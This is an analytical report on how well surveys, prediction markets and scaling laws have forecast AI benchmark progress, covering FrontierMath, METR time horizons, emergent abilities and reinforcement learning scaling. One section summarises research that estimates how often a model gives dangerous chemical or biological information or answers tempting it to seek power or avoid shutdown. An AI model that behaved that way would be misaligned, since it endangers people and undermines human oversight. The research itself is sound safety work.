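The largest miss was on Cybench, and a wrong starting figure explains part of it. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the organisers told respondents the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 1.11 in log-odds over 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, removing 9 of the 20 points of error. Some respondents also thought that companies would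 avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny.

The median forecast was clearly too high for only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents argued that companies trained their models specifically for this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled that the record stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because it estimated that they made up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. If no correct solution could pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, so forecasters may have overestimated how many problems were solvable more than they overestimated the models.

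### Forecasts before and after o3

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks in. The AI Futures Project, a research group that helped design the survey, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

The announcement mattered most for FrontierMath, where o3's reported 24% was already higher than the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points below the eventual result and the later respondents' median about 10 points above it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median of 40% was so accurate partly because the two groups' errors cancelled out.

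Other forecasters overestimated by more. In February 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with the middle half of the distribution between 52% and 78.5%, though only 15 people had taken part. An Epoch AI analyst wrote in May 2025 that he expected the record to clearly exceed 50%, and he still thinks a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. He now believes he gave o3 too much weight. The model's 24% score also came from OpenAI's own test, and the highest score Epoch AI measured for it was 18.7%, so forecasts extrapolated from 24% may have started several points too high.

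These forecasts are among the few clear overestimates of language model capability on record. They were made just after a capability jump, when forecasters expected similar progress over the next year.

### LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast the highest FrontierMath score that would be reached by 2030. The median expert predicted 75%, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Murphy and colleagues define saturation as a score of at least 90% on the three lower tiers, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast that high.

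By September 2026 the record was 94%, according to Todd, who sits on the panel. Models had passed the median expert's forecast about four years early. Because a record can't fall, these medians can be judged too low even before their deadline. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, and models passed that before the end of 2025.

| Date | Best FrontierMath score | Log-odds | Version of the problems |
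|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.9 | original |
| December 2024 | 24% (OpenAI's test) | −1.2 | original |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 | original |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 | corrected |

The last step in the table is partly due to corrections that Epoch AI made in June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers and removed another five. If all 128 had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the December 2025 score of 40.7% would correspond to about 71% on the sound problems. Not every error would have had that effect, so the true figure is probably between 41% and 71%. This makes it hard to say exactly when models passed the panel's 75%, but they had done so by September, whatever the true December figure was.

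### Hard programming problems and METR's 80% time horizon

LEAP also made shorter-range forecasts, which make a fairer comparison with the AI Digest survey. One concerned *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Its maintainers keep adding new problems so that models can't rely on remembered answers. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

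According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, so the institute will resolve the question at 33% or higher. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

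However, the test had only 15 hard problems at the time, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. The four leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. In effect, the median expert had predicted that the best model would go from one solved problem to two during 2026. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model gets lucky is higher when many take the test. A forecast of the record on 15 problems should allow for this luck, which pushes the record up.

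METR's time horizon provided another test. LEAP asked about the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon that METR usually features. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches 8 hours |
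|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. In October Todd wrote that his forecast of about 6 hours seemed to be on track. If he is right, the experts' median will be too low by a factor of nearly two.

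The experts' short-range and long-range forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to what their own short-range forecast implied.

### When AI would match superforecasters

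The institute also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems predict real events. It uses Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, to compare them with superforecasters who answered questions in 2024.

Guesses about when AI would catch up with superforecasters have varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, contrasts the election forecaster Nate Silver's guess of 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two. In LEAP results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

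In a blog post about these results, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that many respondents expected an early win for AI because they thought the benchmark made one easy. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sports or finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. AI developers can also enter new versions every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by chance. The institute had included such doubts in its full report but left the detail out of the post.

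Good Judgment had a point about the summary, but the dates were still forecasts of when a model would reach a given score on this benchmark, even if a superforecaster who answered 2028, for example, thought the score wouldn't mean much.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning the difference in scores was within the margin of error. Parity doesn't settle the LEAP question, which was when AI would beat the superforecasters, but it makes Silver's guess look far too late and favours Cowen's. Of the three LEAP groups, the superforecasters now look closest.

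Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the human side of the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new ones. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two, and acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but only a new contest in which both sides forecast the same questions at the same time could remove its objection.

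Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where an AI system can do well by copying the market price. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, uses 423,396 resolved forecasts to compare 527 entries with that price. It finds that 442 entries are significantly worse than the price and that none is significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, the superforecasters' median and an AI entry named Cassi are both slightly better, by similar amounts. The best humans and the best AI system are therefore both about as accurate as the market on these questions. In Metaculus's contests, professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

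### Why the AI Digest survey beat the panel

The panel's FrontierMath question was harder because panelists had to forecast about five years ahead instead of one. But LEAP's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon were also too low, even though they covered about a year or less.

The AI Digest survey's data suggest that respondents' outlook was not the main cause, although the survey may have attracted people who expected fast progress. Those people included some excellent forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th. But respondents who expected machines to match humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, and were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others (higher is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In LEAP,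 Todd was also more optimistic than most but still guessed too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

The date of the forecasts explains more. Two-thirds of the ranked AI Digest respondents answered after o3 was announced, and those who answered earlier badly underestimated FrontierMath scores, much as LEAP's members did a few months later. LEAP was unlucky with its dates, because GPT-5.2's programming result came just after one survey and METR's result for Mythos came at the very end of another. But when progress is this fast, most surveys will close shortly before an important result, and forecasters can allow for that.

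LEAP's members seem instead to have extended an old trend. If the 80% horizon grew at METR's pre-2024 rate of about 3-fold a year, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.2 hours by the end of the year. At the recent rate of about 10-fold, it would reach 7.5 hours. All three groups' medians are within half an hour of the slower projection. Todd made the same mistake, though a smaller one, when he forecast halfway between the two trends.

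He had also been thinking in percentage points, which makes a forecast far too cautious when scores are still low. This explanation fits the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast well. The starting score was 6.7% (one problem solved out of 15), and the median expert predicted a gain of about 0.8 in log-odds for 2026, but GPT-5.2 gained about 1.9.

It explains much less about FrontierMath in 2026, because the record was already near the middle of the S-curve, where points and log-odds give similar answers. What matters there is the starting date. Each row of this table extends the trend up to December 2025 by nine months:

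| Start of the trend | Projection for September 2026 in points | Projection in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, before o3 (2%) | 67% | 89% |
| December 2024, after o3 (24%) | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%, helped by the corrected problems. Only a forecaster who treated o3's jump as part of the normal pace, and also worked in log-odds, would have come close. Treating the jump that way when forecasting 2025 would have led to a large overestimate, as it did for the Metaculus forecasters who assumed that a similar jump would soon follow. The AI Digest survey therefore succeeded on FrontierMath partly because 2025 brought a moderate gain after the jump.

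### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up its developers' work), all as of 31 December.

Two of the benchmark questions avoid depending on a single test. One asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks on one scale. The other asks for the doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon. To calculate it, the organisers take every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

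$$\text{doubling time}=\frac{\ln 2}{\text{slope of the line}}$$

A single lucky measurement affects this figure less than it affects the record itself.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money site, bet on both questions under the same rules. Their prices are separate from the survey's forecasts and show what another group of AI watchers expected. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra noted that the Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154 in January and had recently risen by 15.5 points a year. That trend pointed to about 169 or 170, and she predicted 169. In April, prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174 and almost a three-in-four chance of at least 170.

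In March, prices on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of just under four months. One trader calculated 3.7 months from the records up to Claude Opus 4.6. The traders put the chance of more than seven months at only 5%, yet about a month later the median forecast of LEAP's experts for the 80% horizon implied a doubling time of about seven months. The two groups were answering slightly different questions, but that can't explain so large a gap.

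By June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* considered some large gains almost certain. They gave a 99% chance that the FrontierMath record on the three lower tiers would reach 80% by the end of the year, and a 96% chance that METR's horizon would exceed 20 hours.

The official grades depend partly on choices the organisers have yet to make. METR added much longer tasks in November, and under the rules, a new set of tasks should be used if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old tasks of the same length. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision. The uplift question may be the most useful for judging how close AI is to automating its own development. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, gives uplift more weight than revenue or time horizons because it is clearer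 what level of uplift would correspond to an AI system that can take over its developers' coding.

Cotra made a forecast for FrontierMath in January, the same month as the survey, when the record was 40.7%. She calculated that her forecast for the index corresponded to about 85% on the lower tiers. She expected the real score to be slightly lower, perhaps 80%, because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark. Her forecast, based on the recent trend and a scale that combines many tests, was far closer than the LEAP panel's, but with three months of the year left, the record was already 14 points above her figure.

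## Developers' predictions from scaling laws

Cotra's forecast for 2026 extended a trend in public scores. A company that trains models can also use private experiments. Before a large training run, it trains much smaller models in the same way and uses their results to predict how well the large model will perform. It makes this prediction with a scaling law, a formula that links the size of a training run to its result.

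### Predicting the loss of a large model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and the developer averages this over many tokens. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can know whether a sentence that starts "She ordered" will continue with tea or soup. The formula therefore includes a floor:

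$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

Here $C$ is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and $c$ is the floor, also called the irreducible loss. The loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the negative exponent $b$.

Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures their losses on text kept out of the training data.

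| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 (prediction) | 1.74 | 0.24 |

The loss falls by 0.60 and then by 0.42, so the second fall is 70% of the first. If every later fall is also 70% of the one before, all the remaining falls add up to 0.98, which puts the floor at 1.50. The fitted law is

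$$L(C)=2.0\,C^{-0.155}+1.50$$

and for a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest small run it gives 1.74. In terms of probability, the typical (geometric mean) chance the model gives to the correct next token rises from 8% to 18%.

A developer who left out the floor and fitted a plain power law to the first and third runs would predict 1.25, which is lower than any model could reach. The calculation with the floor is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.50 instead of 2.48, it would give 1.86 for the large model. Developers therefore train many more than three small models.

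They also have to decide how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more training text. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the most widely used formula has a separate term for each:

$$L(N,D)=e+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $e$ is the floor. Fitted laws of this kind have disagreed. As Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, recount, an influential law of 2020 implied that developers should increase model size faster than data, and another in 2022 implied that the two should grow at the same pace. Zheng's team adds that both papers fitted their laws to existing results without checking the predictions on larger runs.

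### GPT-4's predicted loss and programming scores

OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss is the founding case for forecasts from scaling laws. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a scaling law that included a minimum achievable loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using partial results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

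Loss on a company's code says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce working code. For a set of problems $P$, OpenAI found approximately

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate})]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ means the average over the problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants.

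Using the logarithm of the success rate makes results from weak models informative. A small model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would almost always fail an ordinary test, just like a model that could never solve it. A developer who lets the small model try many thousands of times can measure its success rate, and can then see the rate rise to 1 in 100 in a somewhat larger model, well before users would notice an ability.

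OpenAI based its HumanEval forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how the smaller models performed. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

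OpenAI could forecast results only for the subset of problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Problems that no small model ever solves provide no pass rate to extrapolate, and those are the problems on which a new capability would show up.

The GPT-4 Technical Report also gives no advance prediction for broader tests, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%.

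OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which results are hard to predict. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, based on the bet's expected value. For example, a bet with a 10% chance of winning \$50 and a 90% chance of losing \$10 has an expected value of \$5 − \$9 = −\$4, so it was a bad bet even if the bettor happened to win. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first sees solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The test question breaks that pattern, so a model that has learned to judge by the outcome gets it wrong.

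Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### Llama 3's two-step prediction

Meta tried to predict a complete benchmark score for the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes small training runs that used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. The final run used 3.8 × 10^25, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of these.

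Meta measured how the small models' loss on the text of the correct answers fell with compute, and extended the trend to estimate the large model's loss. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy, and used the curve to predict the large model's accuracy. The predicted accuracy was slightly too low.

For the second step, Meta added results from its earlier Llama 2 models, which had used more compute, because small models show only the lower part of the S-curve. This works for a test on which earlier models do fairly well, but a developer who wants to predict when a model will first do something no model can yet do has no points for the upper part of the curve. ARC Challenge was not such a case, since GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on it 16 months before Meta's paper.

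### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

To forecast accuracy, a developer has to predict the probabilities a model will give to wrong answers as well as to the correct one. For example, a model might give the correct answer to a question a probability of 10% and a tempting wrong answer 12%, while a larger model gives the correct answer 20%. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the probabilities it gives to the other answers. But it still gets the question wrong if it gives the wrong answer 22%, and gets it right if it gives the wrong answer only 15%.

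In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the scoring method affects the correlation between models' benchmark scores and their training compute. They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated the correlation for each question. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer, but only 40% did when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the listed answers. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

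These figures are for single questions. Averaging over a whole benchmark removes some of the noise, which may be why Meta's forecast for ARC Challenge was still fairly accurate.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), written mostly by researchers at Google, collected cases in which extrapolation from small models seemed bound to fail. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply above that point. Google's LaMDA models needed 10^23 operations for the same jump. Chain-of-thought prompting, which contributed to Minerva's result on the MATH benchmark, improved answers to word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

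OpenAI underestimated how much scaling up GPT-3's design would improve results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later got above chance by training PaLM, a model of broadly the same design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute.

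Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the suddenness comes mostly from the scoring. If a task requires $n$ correct steps in a row, each with success rate $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing it is

$$P(\text{success})=p^{\,n}$$

If the loss per step on a ten-step task, −ln *p*, halves each time compute grows tenfold, the loss follows a smooth power law.

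| Compute | Success on one step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 81% |

A developer who gave the smallest model 100 of these tasks would have a 91% chance of seeing no successes. After two increases in compute the score is 18%, and after a third it is 42%. The success rate on a single step was already 50% at the start and rose more slowly with each increase in compute, but the whole-task scores make the ability look sudden. Taking the logarithm of the last column recovers the smooth law, with −ln *P* halving at each increase in compute (6.9, 3.5, 1.7 and so on). This is why OpenAI predicted the logarithm of the pass rate.

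Schaeffer's team found the same pattern in real models. On four-digit addition, GPT-3's accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits fell gradually. With more test problems, even the small models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first.

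The choice of scoring method doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that partly trained models began to improve on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, only once their training loss fell below a certain level. The pattern held with Brier scores and with the probability given to the correct answer, both of which change continuously.

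*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a different difficulty, found in models trained to add numbers. The models differed only in their random seed, which fixes chance elements of training. When tested on longer numbers, they fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous score. If a large model behaves the same way, developers can at best forecast the probability that it lands in the better cluster, and a company that trains its largest model once will see only one outcome.

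Finding a smooth curve afterwards is also easier than using one to make a forecast. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved steadily on six tasks where accuracy stayed near chance, but they couldn't tell from the loss at what model size accuracy would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2024 paper. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation with compute, although the same switch had made some jumps disappear in the 2023 paper.

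Whether a jump of this kind is a "mirage" also depends on what the forecast is for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under one score and gradual under another. For someone defending a computer network against a ten-step break-in, the right-hand column of the table is what matters, because nine successful steps may do no damage. The per-step rate is still worth measuring because it gives a warning several orders of magnitude of compute earlier. But the formula assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which Schaeffer's team acknowledges is a simplification. A system that can notice and repair its mistakes would do better than the formula implies.

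### How often the laws hold for benchmark scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed the simple laws researchers use to predict task performance from loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

Small changes to the test could alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the scores of one research group's models closely followed a scaling law while those of another group's models rose and fell, though both groups had trained on some of the same text collections. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Lourie's team also found that measuring loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

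More encouragingly, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports close fits for accuracy on several common benchmarks. This is compatible with the less encouraging results, because researchers can choose tasks and scores that are easier to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises the evidence as mixed, but reports that loss corresponds well to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the model's size and design change. But developers often change their data. Meta credits its gains from Llama 2 to Llama 3 mainly to better and more diverse data, as well as larger scale.

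### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

Developers also need to know how a finished model will behave once millions of people use it. A test with 1,000 requests can easily miss a behavior that occurs once in 100,000. In the Anthropic-led paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of such rare behaviors in advance.

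The method relies on variation in a model's answers: a request that the model usually refuses may succeed on one try in 10,000. Researchers can estimate this chance, the "elicitation probability", by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability for a particular one. They define $Q(n)$ as the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ exceeds, and assume that $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this shape. They fit the law to only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend it to larger $n$.

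Suppose that the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 1 in 160,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 3,000 chance. Then −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 12 to 8, as $n$ rises tenfold from 100 to 1,000. If this trend continues, two more tenfold increases bring −ln *Q* to about 3.6 at $n$ = 100,000. The riskiest request in a deployment of 100,000 should then produce a harmful answer about 3% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 requests probably produced none.

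The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on questions that tempted the model to seek power or avoid shutdown. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of 10 of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

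Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt to the model and people find new uses for it. The forecasts also concern a model that already exists, so they can help a company decide whether to release it, but they don't predict what the next model will be able to do.

### Reinforcement learning and computing at answer time

The laws for GPT-4 and Llama 3 deal with training on text. Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that covers this stage. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, they used an S-shaped curve:

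$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The pass rate starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It is halfway between the two at compute $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

The Meta-led team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. But doubling compute near the top of an S-curve is an easy test. With made-up values of $R_0$ = 20%, $A$ = 60%, $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,000 hours, the pass rate would rise only from 53% to 56% between 50,000 and 100,000 hours, so a forecast of no change would be wrong by just 3 points.

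The ceiling also depends on details of the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods performed better in short runs but worse in long ones. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on problems held back from the same collection they used for training, so the law is less informative about performance on other kinds of problems.

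Later studies have added evidence, but these limits remain. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes a law fitted to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extrapolated to one with 72 billion. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that predictions were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, and more variable in coding and planning. Zheng and colleagues predicted results in two video-game environments at up to 100 times the compute, but only after replacing the raw game score with a rating based on which program beat which. Their programs were not language models, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

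A factor of two is small compared with the increases companies make. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, according to Khatri's team. The sharp rise in the highest known FrontierMath score at the end of 2024 came with the announcement of o3. So one of the largest jumps in the record came from a much bigger increase in reinforcement learning than the published laws for language models had covered.

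Developers can also spend more computing power when the model answers, for instance by letting it try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 2%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes solve the problem and something, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines this with the older laws in one formula for model size, training data and number of attempts. The formula favours smaller models trained on far more text than the older laws recommended, since each attempt then takes less compute. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way did better with the same amount of compute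 for answering.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes scaling laws as planning tools. A developer can use them to divide a budget, which is much easier than predicting what the resulting model will be able to do.

### A dated forecast for AI agents

Outsiders usually can't apply a scaling law to a leading model because they don't know the inputs. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so nobody outside the company could repeat its calculation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) replaced compute with a model's release date, which is public. The researchers worked at MATS, a research training programme, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

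Their method also has two steps. It first uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. It then uses an S-curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. The forecast distinguishes between a simple scaffold and the best publicly known one. It covers the same dates as the AI Digest survey, so the two can be compared.

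| Benchmark | Formula, simple scaffold | Formula, best scaffold | AI Digest median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the formula for the best scaffold was about as accurate as the survey's median and erred in the same directions. It did much worse on RE-Bench, partly because METR had made little effort to get the best out of the models whose scores went into the formula, as the researchers pointed out at the time. They expected AI agents to match the human expert's score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that score by the end of 2025, within the interval, but the interval was too wide to be of much use for preparation.

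The paper also gave a reason its forecast might be too low. Almost all the models it was based on came from the period when progress depended mainly on training with more text and compute, and o1 had just introduced models that reason at length before they answer. The predictions for Cybench and RE-Bench did turn out to be too low.

Pimpale and colleagues had first tested six versions of their approach on 38 older models. In the two-step versions, predictions of the best scores had typical errors of 8 to 10 percentage points when based on release date, compared with 11 to 20 when based on training compute. The numbers come from few models, and some test periods were as short as two months. Still, the result makes sense, because release date reflects both growth in compute and improvements in method, which a law based on compute alone misses.

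### The next run of a known recipe

The cases differ widely in how far the prediction reached beyond the data, and only one of the forecasts was public before its outcome.

| Prediction | Reach beyond the data | Published before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | at least 10,000 times the compute | no |
| GPT-4 on part of HumanEval | at least 1,000 times the compute | no |
| Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | about 3,800 times the compute | no |
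| Meta's reinforcement learning run | twice the compute | no |
| Anthropic's rare behaviours | up to 1,000 times the requests | no |
| Pimpale's agent benchmarks | 11 months | yes |

The GPT-4 and Llama 3 predictions could extrapolate so far because the small models shared the large model's training methods and the developer knew the compute budget in advance. Such predictions are no longer reliable when the methods change. Hendrycks's team assumed fixed methods when it calculated that scoring 40% on the MATH benchmark would take an impossibly large model, and Minerva passed that score by using different methods.

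A scaling law also doesn't include a date. To predict one, a forecaster has to guess when a company will have the compute and choose to use it. Pimpale's team cites an estimate that the compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. OpenAI moved to a new recipe sooner than that, going from GPT-4 to o1 in about a year and a half. A developer can predict its own next model better from its plans than from this kind of trend, but its plans are much less useful for predicting what a competitor will release.

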